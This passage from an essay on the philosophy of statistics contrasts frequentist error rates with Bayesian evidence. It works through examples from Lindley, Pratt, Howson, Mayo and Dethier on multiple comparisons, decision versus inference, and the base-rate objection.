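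A better Bayesian reply uses the other 99 groups, which are also data. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that the drug works in exactly one group, with each group equally likely. The Bayes factor for this hypothesis is the average of the 100 separate Bayes factors. Most of the other 99 will be well below 1, because a group with no effect usually gives a result near zero. The average is typically about 0.3, or three to one against any effect. This removes the false lead using only the likelihood of the full data.

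This reply works only if the researcher reports every group, so a Bayesian has as much reason as Mayo to demand a full account of the search. The reply is harder to apply when someone invents a hypothesis to fit the data. The statistician George Barnard remarked that there is always a rival hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did. That hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, and a Bayesian can discount it only through a prior that nobody wrote down before seeing the data.

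The two schools can still disagree when every result is reported. Suppose two researchers have identical results for all 100 groups, but only one of them named the successful group in advance. Mayo would assign that researcher's claim an error probability of 0.27% and the other's 24%. A Bayesian would calculate the same Bayes factors for both and would treat them differently only if the first researcher had a reason to expect an effect in that group. Even if the choice was a lucky guess, an error statistician would consider the first researcher's evidence stronger, because that researcher's method would rarely have produced such a claim by chance.

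Even when Bayesians and frequentists agree on a cutoff and use the same test for a hypothesis they chose together, they can still disagree about a later hypothesis that someone found in the data.

### A rule for acting or a measure of evidence?

Minimising the weighted sum means choosing, before seeing the data, the rule with the lowest average loss. The evidence behind that rule's rejections can still vary in strength, and some of it may be weak.

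In an example from Lindley, a measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 under the other. A test that rejects the first hypothesis when the measurement is above 0.95 has an α and a β of 0.05. It rejects at 0.99, although that measurement is equally probable under both hypotheses and so gives no evidence either way. It also rejects at 1.01, which is impossible under the first hypothesis.

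More precise experiments have the same problem. In *Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's confidence concept*, Pratt considers a normal measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of either 0 or 5. The rule that minimises α + β chooses 5 when the measurement is above 2.5 and 0 when it is below, and both error rates are 0.6%. Yet a measurement of exactly 2.5 gives no evidence about which mean is correct.

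In the drug trial with n = 10,000, the frequentist and the Bayesian both reject the null at z = 3.04 and at z = 8. The frequentist reports the same error rates for both results. With even prior odds, the Bayesian gives the null a probability of about 50% in the first case and practically zero in the second. The error rates describe how often the rule errs, while the probability describes what to believe after a particular result, so the two can make different claims without contradicting each other, even when they always make the same decision.

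Frequentists have also disagreed among themselves about which kind of claim a test should support. Kyburg (1977) observes in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities* that the founders of both the Bayesian and the Neyman-Pearson schools saw their theories as theories of rational behaviour, with Fisher as the great exception. But Pearson told Birnbaum in 1974 that his outlook in the 1920s and 1930s had been evidential. He thought people had since concentrated on the behavioural reading "to an absurd extent often".

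Birnbaum's work on genetics suggests why both readings remain in use. Evidence that two genes lie on the same chromosome may help a family decide whether to have another child, or help a geneticist draw a chromosome map. The family has to act, and how serious each possible mistake would be depends on its own circumstances. The geneticist is reporting to readers who will use the result for purposes nobody can foresee, so no single weighting of the two possible mistakes is right for all of them.

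The Bayesians who replied to Birnbaum partly agreed with him about Lindley and Savage's argument. Smith (1977), in *The Analogy between Decision and Inference*, called the argument irrelevant, and Lindley accepted the point because the argument starts by assuming that error rates are what matter. But neither thought this helped the frequentists, and Smith did not consider Neyman and Pearson's theory a reasonable theory of inference. Pratt warned that if tests are not really decisions, the theory that justifies them by their error rates loses its support too.

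Pratt's warning also applies to the weighted sum. The best justification for using the sum is that it minimises the loss from mistakes, and a scientist who says that a test measures evidence cannot rely on that alone. To say how strong a result is, a frequentist has to add something such as a p-value or a severity report, and these can again disagree with the Bayes factor.

Lindley also distinguished inference from decision but connected them more closely. For him an inference is a posterior distribution, which anyone can combine with their own losses to reach a decision. An attraction of this approach is that the family and the geneticist could share one statement of the evidence and use it differently, provided they also share a prior.

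### The base-rate objection

Some philosophers argue that error rates cannot support claims about hypotheses because they ignore how common true hypotheses are. Colin Howson's example is a medical test that gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, both for people with a disease and for people without it. One person in 1,000 has the disease. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the probability that they have it is

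(0.001 × 0.95)/(0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

Howson says a significance tester would reject the hypothesis that the person is healthy, because a positive result is improbable for a healthy person. That conclusion would be wrong 98% of the time. He calls Mayo's version of the reasoning "demonstrably unsound".

Mayo answers that no frequentist would use a significance test here. The person comes from a population with a known rate of disease, so the probability that they are ill is a frequency, and a frequentist can apply Bayes's theorem. Dethier finds the same view in Fisher, Neyman, Pearson and modern textbooks, and concludes that Howson misunderstood the theory. Significance tests are for hypotheses about the population itself, which usually have no such frequency.

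The weighted sum shows the agreement. With equal losses, the base rate gives a/b = 999. A positive result is only 19 times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, so the rule keeps the hypothesis that the person is healthy. If treatment is cheap and safe, the weights change. Treating everyone who tests positive is the better policy once missing a case is more than about 53 times as bad as treating a healthy person. Both schools can accept that a doctor who follows this policy will treat a patient who is probably healthy.

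In a more careful version of the objection, Peter Achinstein argued that even if frequentists do not commit the fallacy, people want a test to give them a good reason to believe a hypothesis. Passing a severe test, he said, does not provide one unless the hypothesis also becomes probable. Mayo replies that scientists care more about how well a test has probed a claim.

Dethier supports Mayo with an argument from the theory of knowledge. John has one lottery ticket and decides to throw it away if more than 10,000 tickets have been sold. If he throws it away, it is almost certainly a loser, but he would have thrown away a winning ticket just as readily, because the number of tickets sold has nothing to do with whether his is the winner. Many philosophers think this is why he does not know that he has lost, however high the probability. The defect shows up in his error rates. If there is a 70%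 chance that sales exceed 10,000, he has a 70% chance of throwing the ticket away if it is a winner and a 30% chance of keeping it if it is a loser. Whatever the chance of exceeding 10,000, the two rates add up to 100%, as they do for a test that ignores the data.

This is a good answer to the claim that only posterior probabilities matter. But Dethier treats a low error rate as necessary for knowledge, not sufficient, and says a high probability may be necessary too. For someone who accepts the prior, a significant result in a very large trial can leave the null probable even when the test has low error rates. Dethier's argument gives that person no reason to ignore the probability.

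Mayo also turns the objection against Bayesians. In her example, Isaac comes from a town where one resident in 1,000 is ready for college, and he passes an aptitude test with 5% error rates. If a Bayesian uses the town's rate as the prior probability that he is ready, the probability after he passes is only 2%. Mayo thinks it is wrong to let his neighbours' record outweigh his own result. Dethier shares the concern, especially because where people live often reflects racial segregation, but doubts that the example will persuade a committed Bayesian. A subjective Bayesian does not have to use the town's rate as Isaac's prior, and can blame a badly chosen prior rather than the method.

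The null in the paradox is harder to assign to a population than the patient or Isaac. Nobody draws the photon's mass at random from a population of masses, so no record shows how often such a value is exactly zero. A frequentist therefore does without a prior, while a Bayesian would base one on the physicist's theoretical reasons for expecting zero.
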